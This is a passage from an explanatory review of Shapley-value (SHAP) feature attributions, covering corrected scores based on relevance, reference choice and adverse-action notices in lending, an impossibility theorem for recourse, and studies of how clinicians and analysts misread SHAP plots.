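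Simply discarding those coalitions wouldn't work, because the badge also gets its whole score from joining coalitions that guarantee nothing. What distinguishes the badge is that it turns them into coalitions that do. Later work builds this distinction into the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the mismatches to the choice of v and sets out properties that a replacement should have. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes them to that choice alone and uses

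v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise.

This resembles the voting games that Shapley and Shubik studied in 1954, where a coalition either wins or loses. Every coalition again counts toward the score, but a feature contributes only when it completes a guarantee. Adding a feature never destroys a guarantee, so contributions can't be negative or cancel out. A feature therefore scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The badge now scores 1 and night scores 0. For the purchase, B's refusal scores 2/3, A's refusal and the duty roster score 1/6 each, and urgency scores 0.

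Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call these "corrected SHAP scores". One advantage is that they don't depend on how the classes are numbered. A classifier that sorts animals into cats, dogs and horses has no meaningful average output, and scores computed with the conditional value function would change if horses were class 7 instead of class 3.

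The corrected scores also lose information. They always add up to 1, however far the prediction is from the average, and they have no sign, so they don't show which features pushed the output up or down.

They are also harder to compute. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that a new value function could fix the problem and still be easy to compute with. For one family of Boolean circuits, ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Scores that are zero only for irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, so they can't be computed quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

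A tool called nuSHAP therefore approximates the corrected scores by sampling the orders in which features join a set. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs, which can be the training data, to check whether a set of features guarantees the output. If no two people in the data share a value for any feature, each feature passes this check on its own and all the features get equal scores, as they did when Sundararajan and Najmi averaged over exact matches.

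Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for measurements of iris flowers, so the results are more mixed than the "essentially no correlation" they report. Low overlap also wouldn't show which tool is misleading, since the two measure different things.

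### Regression and the choice of tolerance

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) uses regression models, whose outputs are already numbers. This addresses the objection that the Boolean examples could be called artificial because they treat "yes" and "no" as 1 and 0 and average them. In one version of the paper's simplest example, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1.

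At the input (1, 1), the first feature guarantees the output of 1. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known and 5/4 with only the second known. The first feature raises the average by 1/4 if it becomes known first and lowers it by 1/4 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is 0. The irrelevant second feature raises the average by 1/2 if it becomes known first and doesn't change it otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues also constructed a continuous model with the same Shapley values and a limit on how fast its output can change, and they argue that equally bad examples exist among arbitrarily smooth models. So the mismatch doesn't depend on sudden jumps or numbered classes.

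Relevance is less clear in regression, though, because the analyst has to choose a tolerance. A set of features counts as guaranteeing the output when fixing them keeps the output within that tolerance. The rent model from earlier shows how much depends on this choice. The Shapley values for the flat of 75 square metres, 5 kilometres from the centre, were 150 for size and 50 for distance. Suppose flats range from 20 to 150 square metres and from 0 to 15 kilometres out.

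| Tolerance | Sets that guarantee the rent | Corrected score of size | Corrected score of distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Only size and distance together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 500 | Size, with or without distance | 1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 10, both features have to stay fixed, so they share the score equally. With a tolerance of 500, fixing the size is enough, because moving the flat changes the rent by at most 500. In any linear model, a small enough tolerance gives every feature the model uses the same score, however different their coefficients are, so the ordinary Shapley values are much more informative here.

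### What the refutation refutes

A defender of Shapley values can accept every calculation and still reject the conclusion. For someone who knows nothing about the visitor, the probability that the door opens is 3/4. Learning that it is night lowers this to 1/2, but has no effect if they already know about the badge. The score of −1/8 is the average of these two effects. It correctly measures how the information shifts the expected output, rather than what guarantees the output.

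Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate part of this defence, that the sign of an irrelevant feature's score might explain the score's size. They answer that the feature plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. That is true, but it shows only that the score doesn't measure such a role.

They have a better argument, based on what proponents promised. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0. If "the prediction" means the model's output across all inputs, the dummy axiom ensures this, and the door is not a counterexample. If it means the prediction for this visitor, the claim is false. The second reading is a natural one, because people usually ask for a local explanation to learn about one case.

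Relevance is not a neutral standard of importance either. Suppose the door also stays shut during a security lockdown, which happens once in ten years. Entry now requires both the badge and the absence of a lockdown, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2. Equal scores suit an engineer who has to certify that the door will open, but a visitor who asks why it opened would hardly give the two equal weight. Létoffé and colleagues define a score as misleading when it doesn't match relevance, and any measure that accounts for how likely a lockdown is could be misleading by that definition.

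The argument has had a mixed reception. NeurIPS, the conference that published the original SHAP paper, did not accept the *Refutation* paper in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that people read the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who defend SHAP by saying that it is effective in practice and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP need to be reassessed. Reassessment is reasonable where a conclusion rests on the ranking alone, but if scientists used SHAP to choose what to test and an experiment then confirmed the result, the evidence comes from the experiment.

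If the defender is right that there are two questions, it is too strong to say that Shapley values have been refuted. The corrected scores are themselves Shapley values, and the 2025 paper attributes the problem only to the value function. The counterexamples do refute a common reading of the scores, that a feature's score is non-zero exactly when the feature mattered to this decision. The visitor with the badge would be wrong to infer from night's score of −1/8 that arriving by day would have changed the decision.

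## Advising a rejected loan applicant

People mostly ask for explanations when a decision goes against them. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a lender's model will want to know why, and what to change. Shapley values can help explain the rejection if it is clear whom the lender is comparing the applicant with, but they are a poor guide to what the applicant should change.

### Choosing the comparison

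By efficiency, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and a comparison output. Kumar and colleagues connect this with social science research on how people explain things, which Miller reviewed in 2019. People tend to explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" usually means "Why did you refuse me when you accepted others?"

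Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game* (a different paper from the 2025 one with that title), turned this idea into a procedure. They call a baseline input a *reference*, and the group from which the analyst draws references a *reference distribution*. Additivity implies that the interventional scores are averages of the baseline scores against one reference at a time:

φᵢ(x) = average of φᵢ(x, r) over the references r

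Conditional scores don't fit this formula, because the group that fills in the absent features changes from one coalition to the next. Merrick and Taly argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references. If a program gives a student's work a B+, for example, the natural comparison is with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everything the class submitted.

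This was tried on a model that predicts whether LendingClub borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, too high for a loan. For each of three reference groups, the table shows how much each feature contributes to the gap between 0.28 and the group's average risk.

| Reference group | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
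| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| All possible values equally likely | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

This person's credit score, income and debt seem irrelevant when the person is compared with all applicants, but they account for 0.07 of the gap when the comparison is with accepted applicants. Merrick and Taly say that the first comparison would mislead the applicant. It correctly shows that these features don't set the applicant apart from the average, but a rejected applicant has more reason to ask how they differ from people who were accepted. In the bottom row, most of the references are people who don't exist, and the address becomes the main reason for the rejection.

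An average over references can also hide large effects. When Merrick and Taly grouped the references by the scores they produced, the applicant's debt ratio raised the predicted risk by 0.04 compared with about a quarter of all applicants. Compared with another 29%, it lowered the risk by 0.05 or 0.06. These effects cancel, so the table shows 0.00. In a model of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, although it had the largest score against more than 60% of the individual references. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking how widely the scores vary before relying on their average.

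The comparison output may not be any real person's output, either. The average risk score at the clinic was 23, but every patient scored 0, 10, 20 or 50. Explaining why a patient scored 50 instead of 23 therefore doesn't tell them how they differ from any particular patient.

A lender can avoid this by comparing the applicant with one acceptable application. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose this method for the bank Wells Fargo, where they worked. They use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in the log odds of default between the two applications, and they discuss several ways to choose the acceptable one:

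- Lenders commonly choose an application with the best or nearly the best value of every feature. Nair and colleagues think typical values, such as medians, are more reasonable.
- The nearest application that the model would accept shows the applicant the smallest change that would be enough. But the lender has only estimated where the line between acceptance and refusal lies, and may find it hard to explain to customers why each of them has a different reference.
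- The lender can also look for the nearest acceptable application that differs only in features the applicant can readily change.

The method works with any of these references, so the main reason given for an applicant's rejection can change with the reference, even when the model is the same. If the reference is a nearly perfect applicant, the main reason may be a shortcoming that most accepted applicants share.

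### Why a score is not advice

Even with a sensible comparison, a score doesn't show which way to move. Suppose a model's approval score depends only on how many credit accounts a person has, which we measure on a scale x where applicants follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The model gives its highest scores to applicants with somewhat more accounts than average, and lower scores to those with fewer or more than that. The average of (x − 1)² is 2, so the average output is 0. Because there is only one feature, its Shapley value is the applicant's output minus this average, which equals the output itself.

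| x | Output | Shapley value | Effect of a few more accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | Raises the output |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Lowers the output |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | Lowers the output |

The person at x = 1 has the highest possible score but would do worse by moving in either direction, like the flat whose rent would fall if it were any larger or smaller. The people at −1 and 3 have the same score as each other but need opposite advice.

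This model has no interactions, no correlated features and no dispute about how to fill in missing features. The problem is that a Shapley value compares the applicant with people whose feature values may be very different, while advice depends on how the model behaves near the applicant's own values.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers every scoring method that has two properties:

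- *Complete* means efficient, with the average output over the reference distribution as the comparison output.
- *Linear* means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This is a narrower condition than the additivity axiom.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one.

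They treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The applicant wants to know how the output would change if feature j moved by up to δ in either direction and everything else stayed the same. Let g₀ and g₁ be two possible answers, such as "it rises with the feature" and "it falls". F₀ is the set of models that behave like g₀ in this range, and F₁ is the set that behave like g₁. A test h looks only at the scores and returns the probability of deciding for g₁. Its quality depends on two numbers:

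specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(scores) over the models in F₀

sensitivity = lowest value of h(scores) over the models in F₁

Specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when g₀ is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of being right when g₁ is true. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and picks g₁ with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1.

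The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the references lie outside the range of ±δ around that value. Second, for both g₀ and g₁, the class of possible models includes every model that follows the given behaviour inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption if g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear.

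Under these assumptions, for any applicant, any feature, any two behaviours, any complete and linear method, and any test h based on its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no test can guarantee a better combination of the two than random guessing.

The proof uses two models that have the same scores but behave differently near the applicant. Suppose that income x, measured on some scale, is spread evenly from −2 to 2 and the applicant is at 0. In one model, the output equals x up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 9. In the other, it equals −x up to x = 1 and then rises with a slope of 7.

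| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at 0 (the applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Output at 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Average output | 1 | 1 |
| Income's score for the applicant | −1 | −1 |

A modest rise in income helps the applicant in Model 1 and hurts them in Model 2, but in both models income scores −1 and any other features score zero. A test that uses only these scores must return the same probability h for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h.

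The general proof works the same way. Completeness makes the score depend on the average output, and changing the model outside the range can give that average any value without affecting the model's behavior near the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. The first is *recourse*, finding a change that would improve a person's outcome, which here requires knowing whether raising or lowering a feature would raise the output. The second is detecting *spurious features*, which means checking whether a model's output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also show that for small enough changes, the model's gradient (its slope at x) reliably separates features that affect the output from features that barely do, while no complete and linear method can.

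### How much a worst case proves

Specificity and sensitivity are each measured as the lowest value over a huge class of models, so one pair of models that a method can't tell apart is enough to prove the theorem. A method could be right about nearly every model that lenders use and still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests also have to work for every case their hypotheses allow, and that there are infinitely many such pairs.

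The class may also include models that a lender wouldn't consider. Nair and colleagues, for example, use a neural network whose output can only move in one direction as certain features increase. If the lender requires that more income never raises the predicted risk, that rules out Model 2. The applicant then knows from the lender's requirement, not from the Shapley value, that more income can't raise their predicted risk.

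Bilodeau and colleagues also measured how often the score's sign differs from the slope's at x = 1 in a much simpler class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For example, if n = 2, a = 1, the feature averages 0 and its square averages 0.75, then the average output is 0.75. The output at x = 1 is 0, so the score is −0.75. But the slope there is +1, so raising x would raise the output. With the same n and feature averages, the signs differ for about 31% of draws of a. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this figure is between 25% and 50% whenever the average of xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1.

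This is weaker than the main theorem, since being wrong 31% of the time is bad but still better than tossing a coin. The proof also assumes that the feature averages zero, but the stated result omits this condition. Without it, the figure can be much lower. For example, when n = 2 and the only reference is someone at x = 0.8, the signs differ about 2% of the time, because the score then measures the effect of moving from 0.8 to 1, which is close to the local slope. A score can therefore be informative about small changes if the reference is nearby. If the reference differs from the applicant in a single feature, the score is exactly the effect of changing that feature between the reference's value and the applicant's. This supports the second and third ways of choosing a reference that Nair and colleagues discuss.

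### Tests on eight datasets

Models trained on real data might still be easier to interpret than the theorem suggests. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of ordinary measurements (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess positions, proteins in *E. coli*, and the ages of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing, and everyday objects). They trained ten neural networks on each dataset. The networks were 80% to 100% accurate on the seven classification tasks and had a mean squared error of 4.5 on the abalone data.

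The experiment used 20 test examples for each network. For every feature tested, each example had 20 altered copies, which moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the right answer was whether the output was higher on average after raising the feature or after lowering it. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. A plot compared correct detections with false alarms at 40 thresholds for turning a score into an answer.

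SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these plots. On the five non-image datasets, simpler methods sometimes did much better, including the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered inputs. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The recourse results are less damaging to SHAP than they look. The test uses the rule that raising a feature will raise the output if the feature's score is above a threshold. This rule fails even for the rent model, where every extra square metre adds 10 to the rent. A flat of 50 square metres is smaller than average, so size scores −100, and with a threshold of zero the rule wrongly implies that more space would lower the rent. Anyone who also noticed that the flat was smaller than average would get it right. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that other researchers use the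 scores this way, so the experiment is a fair criticism of a common practice, but it doesn't show how well a more careful reader would do.

The test for spurious features is fairer because it uses only the size of the score, and SHAP did poorly on it too. For images, though, each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know what happens when one pixel gets slightly brighter.

### A study of cancer trials

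Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example of the practice they criticise. In a 2021 *Nature* study, Liu and colleagues investigated which eligibility criteria for cancer trials could be relaxed, because strict criteria exclude many patients who might benefit. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, used electronic health records to imitate completed trials of treatments for advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022) describes how the software selects patients by different sets of criteria and calculates the hazard ratio for survival in each group. This ratio compares the death rate of patients who got the treatment with that of patients who didn't, and a lower ratio favours the treatment.

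According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, the criteria were the players, and v(S) was the hazard ratio among patients who met the criteria in S. Many common criteria, including some based on laboratory tests, had values near zero. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. Relaxing the criteria more than doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. (The other review says that the ratio rose by 0.05, which would fit poorly with the conclusion that excluded patients could benefit.)

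Liu and colleagues wrote that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". Bilodeau and colleagues warn that conclusions of this kind might be no more reliable than guessing, because the theorem implies that a score of zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature.

They are right that the inference isn't valid in general, because a criterion's effects in different combinations could cancel, as they do for exclusive-or. But the theorem doesn't apply well here. It requires features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and a trial either uses a criterion or doesn't. The coalitions are also more realistic than those of a credit model, because leaving out a criterion gives a different group of real patients, so the analyst doesn't have to invent missing values.

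More importantly, Liu and colleagues also calculated the hazard ratio with the relaxed criteria, which answers the practical question directly. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) cites what appears to be the same study as finding that the hazard ratio varied little between combinations of criteria. If it varied little across all of them, the near-zero Shapley values were not the result of large effects cancelling out.

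### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for models: decide exactly what you want to know, then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, one can try n random values of the feature within the range and see whether the output ever changes. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, an effect of size ε can't be confined to a very narrow part of the range. They give the chance of finding it as

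sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, a range of δ = 0.05 and an effect of ε = 0.01, five tries find the effect 92% of the time. If it occurs only at the very edge of the range, where half as many values reveal it, eleven tries are enough for 91%. The number grows quickly when features change together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity above 90%. That is slow for a large neural network but easy for most credit models.

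A loan applicant also needs to know which changes are possible. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) say in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that US lenders typically send refused applicants a list of the features with the largest scores from methods such as SHAP. They call these "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed features wouldn't lead to a loan. In one of their examples, the most accurate model approves people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000 and refuses everyone else. It approves a quarter of applicants. For someone over 60 with less in savings, age and savings each have an interventional Shapley value of −1/8. A letter based on these values would list savings as a reason, but no amount of saving would get this person a loan. The letter would still list savings if the lender used accepted applicants as references, because both features would then score −1/2.

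Cheon and colleagues propose a *responsiveness score*, which is the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( model approves x + a ), where a is a random possible change to feature j

Suppose a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would lead to approval, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. If every feature scores 0, no single change will help, but the lender can check whether changing several features together would.

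In a real dataset of borrowers, Cheon and colleagues found someone for whom the four features with the largest SHAP scores were all useless as advice. Some, like age, can't change, and no change to the others would have led to approval. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines had responsiveness scores above zero.

A responsiveness score is much closer to advice than a Shapley value, but it leaves out how hard a change would be. Having a guarantor scores 1 because it would be enough to get the loan approved, whether or not the applicant knows anybody who would agree to be one. The score also leaves out how much more income the applicant needs, although a lender that has already run the model on different incomes could easily add this.

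### What US lenders have to tell the applicant

US law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not advice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low isn't enough. But Congress did want applicants to benefit from the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the 1976 legislative history, which gives the example of consumers learning that they had only recently changed jobs.

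The rules on lending have changed a good deal since 2025, but this duty remains. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, withdrew its guidance on refusals by complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The regulation itself stayed in place. A new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One does matter for the earlier discussion of proxies. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the rule removes the "effects test", which covered lending policies with discriminatory results. Regulation B therefore no longer treats such results as a violation in themselves.

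As of August 2026, the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice has to list it.

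The commentary also accepts two ways of choosing reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and each method uses a different reference group.

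| | Payment history | Use of credit | Income | Time in job | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 60 |
| Average of those who just passed | 33 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 81 |
| Average of all applicants | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 75 |
| *Shortfall from those who just passed* | 13 | 9 | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| *Shortfall from all applicants* | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 15 |

If the lender states two reasons, the commentary allows it to name either payment history and use of credit, or income and time in the job.

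Shapley values are therefore a natural way to extend an accepted practice to models with interactions. The conditional version is risky because it could name a factor the model doesn't use. With the interventional or baseline version, the lender still has to justify its choice of reference. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) recommends comparing the refused applicant with people who passed, and notes that scores can add up exactly even if the reference is inappropriate. It also warns that a score for a group of related features doesn't determine what to write in the notice. If everything about an applicant's credit cards forms one group, a bad score could mean a high balance, a low limit, or heavy use of the available credit.

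The applicant's other question remains unanswered, because under the commentary a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the example with credit accounts, the people at −1 and 3 could both receive a letter giving "number of credit accounts" as the reason. The letter would be accurate for both, but one should open an account and the other should close one.

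## How data scientists and clinicians read Shapley values

Experiments can show how often people misread Shapley values. Researchers have measured whether people understand the scores, accept the model's advice, and make better decisions. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

### Early studies

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP scores help people spot a model's false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a random forest had correctly classified certain people as earning more than $50,000 a year. The students saw ten cases twice, first with five features and the model's confidence, then with the SHAP scores as well. They were right 59% of the time without the scores and 61% with them. A further test indicated that any true difference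 was smaller than five percentage points.

The second experiment used a model with 13 features that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. The 57 participants were mostly graduate students who knew the basics of SHAP. The scores again made no significant difference to accuracy, but this estimate was much less precise. It was compatible with anything from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them.

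The scores did change what participants wrote about the pupils in 5 of 14 cases. In one, 11 of the 29 people who saw the scores mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't. Weerts and colleagues concluded that large scores draw attention to features people would otherwise overlook. But one of the five shifts concerned a feature that scored only −0.01, when the largest scores were around 0.1, so a feature may attract attention simply because the plot lists it.

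For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in a US census dataset, trained models on it to predict income, and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore the results. Five used SHAP with boosted trees, and six used a GAM with its own plots. All 11 had a printed tutorial.

| Planted problem | Participants who noticed |
| --- | --- |
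| Age replaced by 38, the average, for a tenth of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Education entered in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours divided into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| Federal employment entered under three different names | 1 of 11 |

The participants noticed these problems in only 11 of 44 opportunities, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and said "All's good!" The agreement proved little, because both results came from the same altered data.

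Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning and asked them to describe the axis that shows the scores. For the plot of a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately, 16.4% described it partly, 23.4% only repeated the axis label, and 54.6% misunderstood it. For the plot of global importance, only 1.9% described it accurately. These figures combine GAM and SHAP users, so they don't show how SHAP users did on their own. On multiple-choice questions about the plots, GAM users were more accurate than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. This fits the simple meaning of scores in additive models, but the two groups also saw different plots of different models.

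About half of the respondents saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the other respondents did. Overall, only 18.3% of respondents gave the model a low rating for deployment. More experienced respondents read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, which is some evidence that training helps.

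### Newer studies of clinicians and fraud analysts

Users have since had years to get used to SHAP, so recent studies are a better guide to current practice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a computer system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, or a result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation. Each form of advice was used for six cases, in a counterbalanced design.

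Clinicians accepted the advice more when it included the clinical explanation than in either other form. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance. These outcomes don't show whether the clinicians understood the plot. They also don't show whether decisions improved, because accepting more advice helps only when the advice is better than the clinician's own judgement. No form offered the clinical explanation without the plot, so the comparison can't show how much the plot contributed to acceptance when the two appeared together.

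Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measured reviewers' accuracy. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, one of them made up of real financial transactions. Reviewers saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features, in the same interface.

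No version of the explanation made the reviewers more accurate than having none, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard technical measures, such as how concentrated the scores are on a few features, poorly predicted how clear or useful people found an explanation.

This doesn't settle which value function is right, because the reviewers were asked to judge the case, not to identify the features the model used, and a correct description of the model may not help them do that. Oliveira and colleagues see the added confidence as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Greater confidence doesn't by itself show that people followed more of the model's mistakes, but it is still a risk because a reviewer who feels sure may skip a further check.

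*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a COVID-19 project in which ten experienced clinicians assessed SHAP and two other explanation tools for a model that predicts whether a patient needs hospital care. In a thesis from the same project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the model's predictions 86% of the time, although only half of the cases were classified correctly. If both figures refer to the same cases, the clinicians followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. The figures cover all three tools, so they don't isolate the effect of SHAP, but they suggest that explanations often fail to reveal a model's errors.

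### What people take the number to be

The most basic mistake is to confuse a score with the model's output. Kaur and colleagues' respondents often said that the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data. Readers can also misjudge a classifier's SHAP scores by treating them as fixed numbers of percentage points, because the scores are often in log odds. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 5% only to about 13%. One SHAP user in the study admitted to not fully grasping the values but assumed there was a good reason for showing them.

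Other people read a score as a causal effect in the world, though it only describes how the model responds to its inputs. One respondent praised the model for giving widowed people a higher chance of a large income "since they are more likely to inherit assets". Another respondent, whose plot had the rearranged names, thought the features it associated with a high income made "actual sense", so a person can evidently find a causal story even for a plot with the wrong labels.

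Readers may also treat a score as a coefficient or as a guide to what they should change, and these readings can lead to opposite conclusions. If a feature has a negative score, someone who reads the score as a coefficient will expect a higher value of the feature to lower the output, while someone who reads it as a shortcoming will want to raise the value. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) gives the second inference as an example of a mistake a user could make after correctly identifying which features contributed most. Neither reading is reliable, as the example with credit accounts showed.

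Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out how such mistakes arise. The participants looked at explanations of a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation showed SHAP scores, another showed changes that would alter the decision, and a third plotted how the output varies with one feature. Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the information they needed. When it didn't, they often answered by making up assumptions about how the explanation worked. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct the mistake. Xuan and colleagues also cite earlier research on another misreading, which is treating the explanation of one prediction as a description of the whole model.

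### Which mistakes a better display can prevent

If someone who fully understood the score could get the answer from it, clearer labels or some training may be enough. Otherwise the answer has to come from another source.

| What the reader takes the score for | What a label or lesson can explain | What the reader still needs for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A predicted probability | The units and the starting value | Nothing more, if the plot also gives the prediction |
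| A feature's importance for everyone | The score concerns one case | Scores for other people |
| A coefficient | The score is relative to a comparison group | The model's slope near this person's values |
| A causal effect in the world | The score describes the model | An experiment or other causal evidence |
| A list of what to change | The score isn't advice | The model's output after possible changes |

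Confusion about labels and units seems easy to fix. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, several cardiovascular professionals were unsure what the axis and units of a SHAP plot meant, but a brief explanation cleared this up, and most then described the plot as intuitive. They also asked for normal ranges, which would help them read a patient's measurements but could create a new misunderstanding, because SHAP usually compares a patient with the average in the data rather than with a healthy person. If most patients in the data have high blood pressure, a patient's high reading could get a score near zero. Using normal values as the baseline would make the scores match the comparison the clinicians had in mind.

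The format of an explanation can matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed. Members of the public and medical students said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. Once the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 kept its advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart, so participants seem to have mainly preferred text. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, 206 clinicians answered comprehension questions about three displays of how SHAP scores changed over several hours. They found a heatmap the most useful.

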